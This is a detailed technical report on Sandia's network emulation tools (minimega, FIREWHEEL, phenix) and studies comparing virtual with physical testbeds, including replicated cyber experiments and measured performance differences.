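read ping.mm
namespace copy3
read ping.mm
```

A namespace is a separate workspace with its own machines, networks and settings. The `read` command runs the script in whichever namespace is active. All three copies have a machine called `client` with the address 10.1.0.2, but their traffic stays separate because their networks have different VLAN numbers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 23* explains that minimega treats the same network name in two namespaces as two networks. If the VLAN numbers start at 101, `office` and `machine_room` would be 101 and 102 in the first copy, 103 and 104 in the second, and so on.

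The script contains 55 seconds of pauses, so setting up 100 copies one after another would take about an hour and a half. Experimenters can avoid most of this wait by running several scripts at once. Each `read` stays in the namespace where it started, even if another script switches to a different one.

The command `clear namespace copy1` shuts down the first copy's machines, stops its recordings and frees its VLAN numbers. Reading the script again then creates a fresh network. A trial of an AI intrusion agent needs this kind of reset, and the other copies can keep running meanwhile.

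On a cluster, the namespace also determines where machines run. Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 50* describes a simple scheduler that puts each new machine on the least loaded server. By default, it measures load by the number of virtual processors already assigned to a server across all namespaces. The scheduler doesn't account for how busy each machine will be, so it can put several demanding ones on the same server while machines on other servers sit idle. The experimenter can assign a machine to a particular server or limit how many others share its server.

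Namespaces therefore separate networks but not processor time. If 100 copies share a cluster and an intruder in one of them starts cracking passwords, machines in other copies may slow down. The results would then depend on one another, although statistics for replicates usually assume independence. An experimenter can at least detect the problem with `host`, which shows how many virtual processors each server has allocated, and `vm top`, which shows how much processor time each machine is using.

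The separation is also meant for what Sandia calls "cooperating users". Anyone with access to minimega can connect a machine to another namespace's network by typing that network's full name. The separation therefore prevents accidents between colleagues, but not deliberate interference by someone with access to minimega's command line.

### Discarding changes and saving them

Many virtual machines can share one disk image because, by default, minimega doesn't let them write to it. Each machine writes its changes to its own temporary file, then reads changed data from that file and everything else from the shared image. A new machine starts with an empty file, so malware that infected the disk in one run is absent from the next.

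Sometimes a researcher wants to keep the changes, for example to see which files an intruder altered. Since version 2.6, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega 2.6 release notes*, minimega has kept the temporary files in each machine's own directory, where a researcher can copy them. But for speed, the default setting ignores the guest's requests to write its data safely to disk, so a copied file may be incomplete even if the guest shut down normally. A researcher who plans to keep the disk should choose a slower, safer setting beforehand.

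The `vm save` command stores a running machine's memory along with its disk, and `ns save` does this for every machine in a namespace. Later runs can start from machines that have already booted, with programs open and users logged in. In 2016, an early version worked only for machines without disks.

Saving runs in the background, so machines in a busy network may be saved at slightly different moments. One machine's saved state might then include sending a message that another's has no record of receiving. Pausing all the machines before saving should avoid most of these mismatches.

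### Controlling and recording the machines

The `cc` commands in the script work through miniccc, a small program that runs inside each guest. It can run commands and copy files into and out of the guest. It usually communicates through a virtual serial cable between the guest and the physical server, so its traffic doesn't appear on the emulated network, and it works even on a guest without a network card. An experimenter can send commands to, say, all the Windows guests in one range of addresses.

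Commands left over from one experiment can affect the next. Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 28* warns that a command stays on the list until somebody deletes it, and any machine that connects later will run it too. If an experimenter restarts only the client in the example, it may send its ten packets again without a new command. Clearing the old commands between runs, or starting each run in a new namespace, prevents this.

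For experiments with a live intruder, miniccc is also a weak point in the emulation. An intruder who takes over a guest could notice it among the running programs, and no ordinary office computer has it. When set up on Windows according to Sandia's instructions, it starts with the highest privileges. It can also open tunnels from the guest to computers outside the experiment, if the experimenter sets them up. The experimenter can switch off the serial connection for individual machines, but minirouter needs miniccc to receive its settings.

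minimega captures packets on the physical server, outside the guest. It can record every packet that passes through a machine's network card, or only a summary of which computers exchanged traffic and how much. Unlike Megatux's monitoring, the recording uses none of the guest's processor time, though it still uses the server's. An intruder in the guest can't see or alter the record. Recording a whole virtual switch takes fewer commands, but on a shared cluster the file may include traffic from other people's experiments.

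An experimenter can also copy one machine's traffic in real time to another machine, such as one running an intrusion detector like Snort. Both machines must be on the same physical server.

### The cluster that Sandia recommends

Sandia's early clusters were small, and their users knew one another, so at first they avoided VLAN conflicts by telling each other which numbers they were using. As more people joined, Sandia designed a standard cluster for the whole laboratory, which had to suit both minimega and FIREWHEEL, Sandia's other main toolset. *A Reference Architecture for Emulytics Clusters* (Floren, Friesen and colleagues, 2017) describes the design in detail.

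Each server has two Intel Xeon processors, 512 GB of memory and a solid-state disk of 400 to 1,000 GB. Floren and colleagues put memory first because it usually runs out before processor time. The cluster has three separate networks:

| Network | Recommended speed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 100 gigabits per second | Traffic between emulated hosts |
| Boot | 10 gigabits per second | Starting the servers and logging in to them |
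| Management | 1 gigabit per second | Switching servers on and off, reading their sensors |

The experiment network has a single central switch, fast enough for any two servers to communicate at full speed regardless of other traffic. A cheaper design with several smaller switches could let heavy traffic in one experiment delay packets in another. The switch also has about 16 spare ports for real equipment. To include a physical firewall, for example, an administrator plugs it into two of these ports and assigns the ports VLAN numbers that the experiment uses.

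The servers load their operating system over the boot network and run it from memory, as KANE's desktops did. Sandia's vmbetter tool builds operating system images for both the servers and virtual machines from a list of Debian Linux packages.

Users reserve servers through a tool named igor. Each reservation has a fixed start and end time, because people often take part in Emulytics experiments and need to know when they will begin. Supercomputers normally queue jobs instead and run each one when there is room. When a reservation starts, igor sets the reserved servers to load the user's image. It also has the central switch add a second, outer VLAN tag to all their traffic, so two users can use the same VLAN numbers and even the same hardware addresses without a conflict.

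In 2017, users still had to start their experiments by hand once they had their servers. Floren and colleagues listed launching experiments and collecting results automatically as future work.

### Advertised and documented scale

The 2016 slides advertise virtual networks of "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (possibly millions)" for Emulytics as a whole, but they give no example of a minimega run that large. Sandia's best documented large runs, on Thunderbird and for MegaDroid, used earlier software.

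The project's home page, Sandia National Laboratories' *What is minimega?*, claims more modestly that the program can start, within a few seconds, as many machines as a server's memory can hold, and more with the memory sharing that MegaWin used. At the default 2,048 MB per machine, a server with 512 GB of memory holds 256 machines without sharing, so 100,000 machines would need about 390 servers. If each machine needed only the 25 MB of Thunderbird's tiny Linux machines, plus 8 MB for QEMU, a million would fit in the memory of about 63 servers. But each server would have to run some 16,000 machines, and those machines could do almost nothing.

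The same arithmetic applies to copies of a small network. The example above has three machines of 512 MB each, so one server has enough memory for about 340 copies, or more than 1,000 virtual machines. If the server has 32 processor cores, each core runs about 32 virtual machines, which works only while most of them are idle.

The supply of VLAN numbers also limits a reservation to about 2,000 copies, because there are only about 4,000 numbers and each copy uses two. Six servers have enough memory for that many copies. A model of a company with 50 separate networks would reach the limit at about 80 copies. Splitting the cluster into several igor reservations gives each reservation its own set of numbers. Tunnels could in principle do the same for each namespace, but Module 50 lists the reuse of VLAN numbers as unsupported.

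### Outside users and maintenance

Purdue University was the first academic institution to receive minimega from Sandia for general teaching and research, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Expanding access to cyber research tools*. Earlier academic partners had worked at the laboratory or connected to its systems remotely. Sandia staff helped install the software and ran workshops for faculty. *Case Studies in Experiment Design on a minimega Based Network Emulation Testbed* (Kocoloski, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) describes using minimega to evaluate systems built for a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

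Development has slowed since then. Sandia published five numbered releases from 2016 to 2019 but only three from 2020 to 2024. The latest release listed on the home page in January 2026 was version 2.9, from January 2024. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega 2.9 release notes*, the main additions were copying and pasting text into virtual machines and a way to list and close miniccc's tunnels. Version 2.9 also removed igor, which continues as a separate project called igor2.

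A package index lists newer code, dated 30 August 2024, for Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega* (2024), and Sandia regenerated the command reference on 12 January 2026. The training material is older. Its instructions for installing miniccc were last updated in 2022 and use Windows 7 and Ubuntu 16.04, so a new user who wants to emulate a current office network will have to adapt them.

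## FIREWHEEL and phenix: describing and repeating experiments

A minimega script can start hundreds of machines, but an experiment also needs software on them, activity on the network and a record of what happened. Gabert describes a model of I2P, a network that hides the locations of the websites on it. Malware authors had moved their control servers there, and Sandia was working with a researcher at Georgia Tech to stop them. The team installed I2P on emulated Ubuntu desktops, gave this private copy of the network its own encryption keys, and set every part to report its activity. They modeled the surrounding Internet using statistics from research papers. Each emulated user browsed one website in an endless loop and did a few other simple things.

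The model pointed to a likely cause of a network anomaly from the year before. It also showed that a corrupted router entry did not break I2P, although it had looked as if it might. Gabert warns that results like these can be artifacts of the model. To check for that, another researcher needs a full written description of the network layout, the software and its settings, what each machine does and when, and which data to collect. It must also include how to reset the machines between runs, because otherwise the second run would start from different conditions.

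Orchestration software turns such a description into running machines, scheduled actions and collected data. Sandia's two main tools for this, FIREWHEEL and phenix, both use minimega to run the machines.

### FIREWHEEL and its 100,000 machines

A research organization in the Department of Defense wanted an Internet-like network of more than 100,000 Windows and Linux virtual machines, with fast set-up and large-scale data analysis. *Firewheel* (Gabert, Vail and colleagues, 2015) reports that no national testbed could provide this. Sandia wrote the first version of FIREWHEEL in a hurry for this customer, then began rewriting it in June 2013 to make it more stable.

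The new version started 72,000 Ubuntu machines on 96 servers in 15 minutes, including the time the emulated routers took to work out their routes across a model of the telephone company Sprint's global network. Each server had 16 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and ran 750 machines. Those machines had a nominal 256 MB each, or about 190 GB in total, so FIREWHEEL relied on a faster version of KSM, the memory-sharing feature that MegaWin had used. At the same density, 100,000 machines would need 134 servers. The cluster that Gabert and colleagues describe had 120, enough for 90,000 machines, and they don't report a run of the size the customer had asked for.

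In 2015 FIREWHEEL controlled KVM directly. It now does so through minimega, which is the only supported way to run an experiment, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *FIREWHEEL Experiments*.

A FIREWHEEL user describes an experiment in Python, using reusable pieces called model components. A component is a folder that can hold code, disk images and files for the machines. Its code adds to a graph in which each vertex is a machine and each edge is a network connection. One component might lay out an office network, while another turns some of the vertices into Windows desktops and a third puts a monitoring program on all of them. FIREWHEEL keeps track of which components depend on others. Once every component has run, the graph describes the whole experiment.

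Because the description is a program, a user can enlarge a network by changing a number, or run the same attack on a different network by swapping one component. But the supplied components are limited. Sandia National Laboratories' *Quickstart* warns new users that they will probably have to write their own topologies and work out how to install their software without an Internet connection.

### Scheduled actions

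The minimega script in the previous section used fixed pauses based on guesses about how long the machines would take to boot. FIREWHEEL instead gives each machine a schedule of actions, such as copying a file, installing a program or generating traffic. Sandia National Laboratories' *VM Resource Schedule* explains the scheduling rules.

Negative times give the order of set-up steps rather than a time in seconds. Everything scheduled at −100 on a machine finishes before anything at −99 begins, however long it takes. The machines set up independently, and each one waits at time 0 until all the others reach it. FIREWHEEL then sets a common start, usually about 60 seconds later, and positive times are in seconds from that start.

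In Sandia National Laboratories' *Simple Server Tutorials*, a client downloads a file from a web server and measures how long it takes. Sandia's code for the tutorial puts a settings file on the client at time −5 and starts the web server at time 1. The client then downloads the file and records the download time in a machine-readable format.

The wait at time 0 ensures that no traffic starts before the network is ready. However, a single machine stuck in its set-up would hold up the whole experiment, which is more likely with 72,000 machines than with two. After the common start, FIREWHEEL launches each action on time without waiting for earlier ones to finish, so the client's request could fail if the web server were slow to start. A heavily loaded physical server can also delay an action, though Sandia expects the delay to be no more than about a second. Sandia advises writing experiments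 so that programs retry after a failure.

Reboots work properly only during set-up, when Windows software often needs them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using VMRs in an Experiment* warns that rebooting after the common start can disrupt the timing of later actions.

A user can pause a schedule to inspect the machines, but the machines and their programs keep running. FIREWHEEL delays the remaining actions by the length of the pause, so a 60-second pause at time 5 moves an action from time 10 to time 70. To stop the machines too, Gabert's group built Staghorn, which freezes an entire emulation and saves it along with the state of its network. minimega's own save command can save machines at slightly different moments. With Staghorn, researchers could return to the same point many times, change a single packet and see how the outcome differed.

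### The open-source release

FIREWHEEL was internal to Sandia for about a decade. Sandia's software record, *FIREWHEEL*, covers the open-source release of version 2.7 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates that version to 15 November 2024. Seven more releases followed, and the latest as of May 2026 was version 2.12.0, released on 5 May. Sandia has therefore been updating FIREWHEEL much more often than minimega, which FIREWHEEL depends on.

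### phenix: topology files, scenario files and apps

phenix comes from Sandia's work on industrial control systems, where it sets up the emulated plants and power grids of SCEPTRE. The software record, Sandia National Laboratories' *phenix v. 7.0*, describes it as a layer on top of minimega that organizes the network, application and scenario information for an experiment.

The user writes this information in text files. A topology file lists the machines, their addresses and their connections. An optional scenario file names the apps that should add something to the network, with settings for each. As Sandia National Laboratories' *Workflow* explains, creating an experiment from these files and starting it are separate steps. On the command line, a first experiment with no scenario takes three commands:

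```
phenix config create helloworld.yaml
phenix exp create test1 -t helloworld
phenix exp start test1
```

The first command loads the topology file, the second creates an experiment called `test1` from it, and the third passes the experiment to minimega, which boots the machines and configures the network. The web interface has buttons for the same steps. It also shows a picture of each machine's screen, which users can click to open the machine in the browser. This suits exercises in which people use the emulated computers directly. However, the ready-made version of phenix has logins disabled, so the administrator of a shared cluster has to build a version with them enabled, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Welcome to phenix*.

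An app is a separate program that receives the whole experiment from phenix as structured text and returns an altered version. Sandia National Laboratories' *phenix apps* gives the example of protonuke, a traffic generator from the minimega project. The scenario file has one line of settings for the client, including the address to request web pages from, and another for the server. The app writes each line into a file on the right machine. The user can test different traffic on the same network by editing the scenario without changing the topology.

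Some apps had trouble with several experiments at once. As of 2024, the `mirror` app, which copies traffic to a monitoring machine, failed if two experiments used the same name for that machine, as copies of one experiment normally would.

phenix can also work with git, a system that records every change to a set of files. When someone changes the description of a network, phenix can update the experiment and restart it automatically, and the history in git shows what the description was on any given date.

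### SCORCH: automating a run

Starting a phenix experiment only brings up the network. SCORCH, a phenix app, then carries out a sequence of actions to launch the attack and collect the results. Hernandez (2022), in *Sandia Emulytics Overview*, places SCORCH at the top of Sandia's set of tools, where it changes an experiment's parameters and reruns the experiment automatically.

The phenix app collection (Sandia often writes "phēnix") includes 20 SCORCH components, each for one kind of action. Someone repeating the port scan from the first section could use `pcap` to record packets and `snort` to start the intrusion detector, then use `cc` to launch Nmap on the intruder's workstation. Afterwards, `collector` would fetch the log files. `hoststats` could record how busy the physical servers were, which would help the researcher find runs in which Snort missed packets only because the server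 was overloaded.

Two other components, `art` and `caldera`, run attack techniques from public collections. No component is specifically for resetting machines to their original state, though `mm` can send any minimega command, including those that shut machines down and start new ones. A researcher who needs a clean network for every run must add a reset to the sequence or restart the whole experiment.

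### Choosing between the two

| | FIREWHEEL | phenix |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Python components that build a graph | Topology and scenario files, which apps can alter |
| Timed actions | A schedule for each machine, with a common start | A sequence of SCORCH components |
| Starting again | One command resets the testbed and rebuilds the experiment | Stop and restart the experiment |
| Controls | Command line | Command line or web interface |
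| Licence | Apache 2.0 | GNU General Public License 3.0 |

FIREWHEEL is the better choice for networks too large to write out machine by machine, and for studies that vary the network itself. phenix is easier to learn because people can read its topology files without knowing Python, and it already has apps for industrial equipment. It also has a `scale` app for large deployments, so FIREWHEEL's advantage with large networks is more a matter of convenience than of a fixed limit in phenix.

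FIREWHEEL and phenix also differ in how they run experiments simultaneously. phenix keeps a list of experiments, and a user can start or stop each one by name. FIREWHEEL's `restart` command ends the running experiment and resets the testbed. Gabert and colleagues ran several experiments at once by dividing the cluster into parts. This takes more planning, but it prevents a busy experiment from taking processor time from the others.

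FIREWHEEL and phenix have few users in common. Sandia National Laboratories' project page, *FIREWHEEL*, lists research on statistical methods for emulation, on distributed ledgers (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and on tracking cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. It also lists a 2024 paper by Oesch and colleagues on a training environment for AI agents that defend networks. phenix is mainly for people who study control systems with SCEPTRE.

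With either tool, repeated runs of the same experiment can still differ. For the attack on name servers mentioned in the first section, Gabert plotted response times from ten trials together, with the first trial marked separately. According to the project page, it is "trivial to run hundreds of experiments" with FIREWHEEL. Doing so takes little typing, but every experiment runs in real time, so hundreds of them can still take a long time.

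### Nearly 800 runs for DARPA's Searchlight

The best-documented use of a written experiment description with minimega comes from DARPA's Searchlight program and did not involve FIREWHEEL or phenix. The program's goal was to let an organization briefly slow its own low-priority traffic on the Internet so that its important traffic would get through. A team from the University of Southern California and Sandia evaluated three systems built for the program, using minimega on the DETER testbed. Kocoloski and colleagues report nearly 800 runs in about three weeks, or roughly 38 a day.

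The team found that minimega was reliable but that its commands were too detailed for this pace. FIREWHEEL wasn't open source at the time, and the team wrote its own description format, with one part for the network and another for its traffic. A compiler, a program that translates one language into another, turned both parts into minimega commands and scripts.

The `net` lines in a minimega script, which list each machine's networks, were hard to write for routers with many connections. The team's format names the links instead:

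```
connect_vms h0 c0
connect_vms h1 c0
```

This connects two hosts, `h0` and `h1`, to a router, `c0`. The compiler gives each link its own VLAN number and puts a virtual network card at each end. In the style of the earlier minimega script, the result would be:

```
vm config net link0
vm launch kvm h0
vm config net link1
vm launch kvm h1
vm config net link0 link1
vm launch kvm c0
```

A misspelled link name in this longer version would create a valid new network with one machine on it, so minimega would probably not report an error.

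The traffic part is a single file that lists applications, the hosts that use them and any settings. An entry for video, for instance, might set `h0` as the viewer, `h4` as the server, and the resolution. The compiler gathers the entries for each host and writes one script to start its programs and another to stop them. Inside each guest, minimega's miniccc program then runs the scripts. Most of the traffic came from protonuke. The team added video, played in a real Chrome browser, and text editing over a remote login, for which they replayed a recorded session at different typing speeds.

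The first system, APROPOS, tries to discover the layout of a network. The team tested it on 12 topologies, changing only the network file, and compared its maps with the layouts they had written. Four of the topologies tested whether it could trace the path between two points. It succeeded on three, including a ring of five routers where packets went only clockwise. On the fourth, it did not detect that the routers were splitting traffic between equally good paths.

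Fresnel identifies the kind of traffic in a stream of packets, even inside an encrypted tunnel. Its evaluation needed the most repetition. On a network of 18 machines, the team combined 16 kinds of traffic into 26 mixes and made over 500 runs, or about 20 per mix. Kocoloski and colleagues don't report how accurate Fresnel was, so the case is evidence only about the tooling.

DQM manages competing traffic from inside the network. In one example, four streams shared a link of 50 megabits per second. Two took a fixed 9 megabits per second each, leaving 32 for a high-priority and a low-priority stream. The team left DQM off for five minutes and then turned it on for five. With DQM on, the low-priority stream fell to about 5 megabits per second and the high-priority stream reached about 25, as the operator had specified. The result is clear, but it comes from a single run, and the team gives no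 figures for the variation between replicates.

DQM also exposed a fault in the emulation. Open vSwitch learns where each machine is from the hardware addresses on arriving packets. DQM diverted some packets through an extra machine, so an address could appear on an unexpected port, and replies could take a different path. The switch then lost packets or sent copies to every port. A real cable contains no switch, so an evaluator who missed the fault would have blamed DQM for losses caused by minimega's links. The team fixed the problem by programming the two ends of each link into the switch in advance, so it no longer had to learn them.

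Some of protonuke's servers expected to fetch content from the Internet, which the emulated machines couldn't reach, so the team prepared the content beforehand. Many people shared the same disk images, which minimega protected from accidents by discarding changes by default. Only one person had the job of making permanent changes.

The networks that Kocoloski and colleagues show have about 20 machines at most, so the Searchlight work is good evidence that a small team can repeat small emulations hundreds of times. FIREWHEEL's 72,000 machines are evidence that Sandia could start a very large emulation. Even together, these results don't show that a large emulation has been repeated hundreds of times.

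Other testbeds have their own description languages. Emulab's was based on the one for ns-2, an older network simulator, so it was familiar to researchers who had used simulations. MAGI for DETER, OEDL for testbeds that use the OMF software, and Rumba for American and European research networks are also designed to control the order and timing of events and to recover from errors. The Searchlight format lacked these features, which the team named as a possible next step.

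## Comparing virtual machines with physical ones

The Searchlight results are useful only if minimega's virtual machines behave like real computers. Kocoloski and colleagues justified this assumption by citing a Sandia study that compared the two directly. For that three-year project, Jonathan Crussell, Thomas Kroeger and their colleagues ran over 10,000 experiments and processed more than half a petabyte of data, or about 50 gigabytes per run. In each experiment, one web client fetched pages from one web server.

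Other researchers had already shown that virtualization adds delay and reduces network speed, so Crussell, Brown and colleagues looked mainly for differences in behaviour, according to the project's final report, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Emulations* (2019). A slow emulation may still go through the same steps as the real network, and an experimenter can allow for the difference in speed. It is harder to correct for programs that receive their data in different pieces, or for packets that arrive in a different pattern.

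### One client and one server

In the main experiment described in *Virtually the Same* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019), the client ran ApacheBench, a standard program that requests the same page repeatedly and counts the replies. The server ran protonuke, minimega's traffic generator. In most tests, ten threads on the client sent requests for 90 seconds or until they had completed 500,000.

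The team used pages of 500 bytes, 1 megabyte and 16 megabytes, and links of 1 and 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). They also compared two network drivers on the virtual machines. A network driver is the software an operating system uses to control its network card. The e1000 driver works with an emulated Intel card, whose behaviour the physical server has to reproduce in software. Virtio was designed to make virtual machines faster and does not imitate real hardware.

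The team repeated each experiment ten times. Every virtual machine had eight virtual processors, 2 GB of memory and a physical server to itself, so no server was oversubscribed. All the machines, virtual and physical, ran the same Linux kernel and very little other software.

Crussell and colleagues called two results similar if their averages differed by no more than 10 percent. They describe this threshold as arbitrary and say an expert may need to set a different one for a particular application. The table gives the average number of requests per second.

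| Link | Page size | Physical | Virtio | e1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 500 bytes | 14,420 | 13,590 | 6,476 |
| 1 Gbps | 1 MB | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| 1 Gbps | 16 MB | 6.97 | 7.09 | 7.05 |
| 10 Gbps | 500 bytes | 13,080 | 13,631 | 6,734 |
| 10 Gbps | 1 MB | 638 | 590 | 144 |
| 10 Gbps | 16 MB | 50.0 | 44.5 | 13.2 |

Virtual machines using the virtio driver performed within 10 percent of the physical machines in five of the six tests and were 11 percent slower in the other. Those using the e1000 driver were within 10 percent in only two tests.

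Those two tests are also the least informative. Sending 112 one-megabyte pages a second takes about 900 megabits per second, which nearly fills a 1 Gbps link, so any machine fast enough to fill the link would get the same result. On the faster link, the physical machines used only about half the capacity for pages of this size, so the speed of the machines mattered. There, e1000 reached less than a quarter of the physical rate.

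The virtual machines' links were also emulated. The servers hosting them had 100 Gbps network cards, and minimega used the Linux tool tc to slow the traffic. The team suspected that the way tc does this explained why virtual machines sometimes outperformed physical ones.

### The 13-second stalls

To find out why e1000 was so slow, the team examined the recorded packets. In many runs, connections had frozen for 13 seconds or a multiple of 13. The client had acknowledged the server's data, but the server behaved as if no acknowledgement had arrived. The virtual machine's system log showed that Linux had reset the network card several times because outgoing data had been stuck in its queue. The team traced this to a known bug in the driver and planned to discard affected runs in future.

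The bug may not explain the whole shortfall. A 90-second run would need about four such stalls to lose more than half its requests. The ten repeats with 500-byte pages at 1 Gbps were also too consistent for a few bad runs to have lowered the average. The published margin of error implies that none exceeded about 9,700 requests a second, far below the physical rate of 14,420, so either every run stalled or e1000 is slow even when it works properly.

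An earlier test suggests another cause. In 2017 slides also titled *Virtually the Same*, Crussell and colleagues counted the requests a client completed in 60 seconds with a feature called offloading on and off. With offloading, the operating system can send the network card a large block of data, which the card splits into packets. Without it, the system sends each packet separately, which takes much more processing when the card is itself a program. With one client thread, virtual machines using e1000 completed 903 requests with offloading and 259 without. The physical machines completed about 880 either way.

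The choice of driver still matters. The command reference from Sandia National Laboratories lists e1000 as minimega's default. FIREWHEEL selects virtio by default, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Source code for minimega.emulated_entities*. The same network could therefore perform quite differently depending on which tool an experimenter used to build it. In minimega, switching to virtio takes one extra word:

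```
vm config net 100,virtio-net-pci
```

This connects the machine to VLAN 100 with a virtio card. No physical computer has such a card, so it is an easy clue for malware that checks for virtual machines, as the Storm worm did.

### System calls and packets

The virtual and physical machines differed more in how they delivered each page. The table gives averages for one-megabyte pages at 1 Gbps.

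| Measurement | Physical | Virtio | e1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read calls per page | 547 | 325 | 395 |
| Recorded packets per page | 68 | 77 | 106 |
| Jitter, in milliseconds | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A system call is a program's request to the operating system. A program makes a read call, for example, to get data that has arrived. The server sent the same number of bytes per page in every case, but the physical machines needed many more read calls to collect them. The team attributed this to offloading, which can also merge several incoming packets into one block, so each call returns more data.

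The physical machines were inconsistent too. With their 10 Gbps cards, which have a different driver, they needed only 260 read calls per page, close to virtio's 276 at that speed. Changing the physical card thus made more difference than replacing physical machines with virtual ones. An experimenter who needs to match this behaviour has to know which card the real computers have.

The team also compared the order of system calls, using Markov chains. A Markov chain of this kind records how often each call follows each other call. In the paper's example, a program searches a file line by line. It opens the file successfully with probability 0.99. After reading a line, it reads another with probability 0.75 or closes the file with probability 0.25. The probability of the sequence open, read, read, close is therefore

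0.99 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

For this comparison, the team used 500-byte pages, the 1 Gbps link and a single client thread. They combined ten runs for each kind of machine and dropped the rarest transitions. The client's chains then had identical structures on physical, e1000 and virtio machines, with nearly identical probabilities. The server's chains differed on up to 22 percent of the transitions.

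Next, the team built a separate chain from each of the ten physical runs and checked every run against each chain for transitions that the chain had never recorded. The 100 comparisons for each kind of machine turned up 32 new transitions in the physical runs and 26 each in the e1000 and virtio runs. By this measure, a virtual run was no more unusual than another physical run. All the new transitions occurred within the first million calls, mostly while the programs were starting up.

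A further test was harder to interpret. The team calculated how probable each run was according to the physical chains. Over two million calls, the virtio runs were less probable than the physical ones by a factor of 10 to the power of 33,288, a difference of only about 4 percent per call. The e1000 runs were more probable than the physical ones, by a factor of 10 to the power of 5,531.

That result shows that the calculation is a poor test of similarity. A run consisting only of the most common transitions would score higher than a typical real run. The team suspected that the chains used too little history, since each transition probability depended only on the previous call. In initial tests with two previous calls, the physical runs became more probable than the e1000 runs on average. But many runs now contained new transitions, which reduced their probability to zero and left few runs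 to average.

The packet counts also need careful interpretation. An ordinary Ethernet packet carries at most about 1,460 bytes of a web page, so a one-megabyte page takes nearly 700 packets. The much lower counts in the table suggest that the recordings captured the large blocks that offloading produces instead of the packets on the cable. The team also recorded the physical machines' traffic inside the computer running the workload, but recorded the virtual machines' traffic outside them, on the physical server. They later acknowledged that this hid any changes made by the virtual network card.

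The two drivers ranked in the opposite order on jitter, the variation in packets' travel time across the network. The e1000 driver was closer to the physical machines at every page size, while virtio's jitter was only about 40 to 60 percent of the physical machines'. Virtio would therefore be a good choice for studying download speeds, but it could hide problems in a video call, which depends on packets arriving at regular intervals.

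### How recording affected the comparison

All this recording used processor time. The team repeated some of the tests with recording turned off, and their figures allow a second comparison between virtio and the physical machines:

| Link | Page size | Virtio against physical, with recording | Without recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 500 bytes | 6% slower | 13% slower |
| 1 Gbps | 16 MB | 2% faster | 2% faster |
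| 10 Gbps | 500 bytes | 4% faster | 4% slower |
| 10 Gbps | 16 MB | 11% slower | 30% slower |

Recording packets slowed the physical machines by 12 to 17 percent in the three tests where the link was not full, but slowed virtio by only about 5 percent with small pages. The team believed that the packet recorder, tcpdump, slowed the physical machines because it ran on the same machines that handled the web traffic. Recording therefore brought the virtual and physical results closer together. Without it, virtio falls outside the 10 percent threshold in two of these four tests.

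Differences in hardware may have narrowed the gap further. The physical tests ran on an older server model with 24 logical processor cores, and the virtual machines ran on a newer model with 64. Each virtual machine could use only eight virtual processors, but its server had plenty of spare cores to run the virtual network card and record packets. A test on identical servers might well show a larger gap.

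Crussell and colleagues conclude that the virtual testbed was "reasonably close" to the physical one, and within 10 percent in many cases. In their slides for the 2019 conference talk, they shorten this to "within 10%", which is too strong. The study supports using virtio for a simple web workload on servers with spare capacity. It included no routers, firewalls or Windows machines, and no request depended on an earlier one. Swiler and colleagues also used one client and one server when they compared emulation with simulation, so their work adds little evidence about these untested conditions.

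*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends a stricter procedure that would help with some of these problems. Researchers set a separate tolerance for each measurement, based on the model's purpose. They then run the same test simultaneously on the physical and virtual networks, and compare whole distributions as well as averages. They also decide which runs count as failures before collecting any data. Under that rule, Crussell's team would have had to decide how to treat stalled runs before seeing how e1000 performed.

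### Running an experiment 10,000 times

The project also tested minimega itself. In *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* (2019), Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues explain that people typically used minimega to set up a network a handful of times. Thousands of repetitions exposed faults that such use had not. For example, a rare bug in packet recording crashed minimega.

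Other bugs left traces of one run on the server during the next. minimega sometimes failed to detach a container's file system from the physical server when an experiment ended. The slides for the team's August 2019 talk show a server with 96 file systems still attached. These leftovers can use up a server's resources.

The team used igor to divide the cluster into groups of three physical servers so that one crash would not stop many experiments. In each group, one machine controlled the experiment and the other two ran the client and the server. With 48 physical servers, the team could run up to 16 experiments at once. At 90 seconds each, 10,000 runs would take more than ten days one after another, but less than a day across 16 groups, not counting the time to start the machines and process the data.

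A script put the runs in random order and sent each to the next free group. With random order, a gradual slowdown in a cluster over several days affects all the settings about equally instead of making the ones tested last look worse.

Collecting the data was harder than starting the runs. The files were too large for minimega's usual way of copying them out of a guest, so each virtual machine wrote its data to an extra virtual disk. Machines that didn't shut down cleanly sometimes corrupted this disk, and the team lost some data. When a server ran many containers, sysdig, the program that recorded system calls, also missed some calls without reporting it, whereas tcpdump reports how many packets it has lost.

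A single run with small pages could produce 500,000 connections, each with 78 statistics, or 39 million numbers. The team stored only summaries, such as averages and standard deviations, in the database and kept the original files in case they needed more detail.

With so much data, almost any difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large. But a significant difference can be too small to matter, as in the team's example of a setting that reduces packet delay by 0.1 percent. The team also warns against comparing many measurements and reporting only those that differ. At the usual 5 percent significance level, testing 78 unrelated statistics would produce about four false positives on average if nothing had changed.

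Most measurements hardly varied between repeats, and some had a standard deviation of zero. The team concluded that this type of work may not need to maximize the number of repeats. This is reasonable for estimating an average on lightly loaded servers, but a small number of repeats will usually miss a rare fault. If a bug affects one run in 1,000, ten runs have a 1 percent chance of showing it, and a 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 runs. In trials of AI intrusion agents, researchers could mistake such a bug for a failure by the agent.

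### Up to 80 pairs on the same servers

By August 2019 the team had begun to study contention, the competition for resources that the main experiment had avoided. They ran more and more separate client-server pairs on the same hardware, up to 80. In early results, performance fell sooner than they had expected.

In some tests with two or four pairs, however, each pair was faster than a single pair running alone, and the slides report surprising improvements with fewer than 12. The team had not yet explained this. An experimenter therefore can't assume that running one copy of a network on an otherwise idle server gives the most typical result, or even the fastest.

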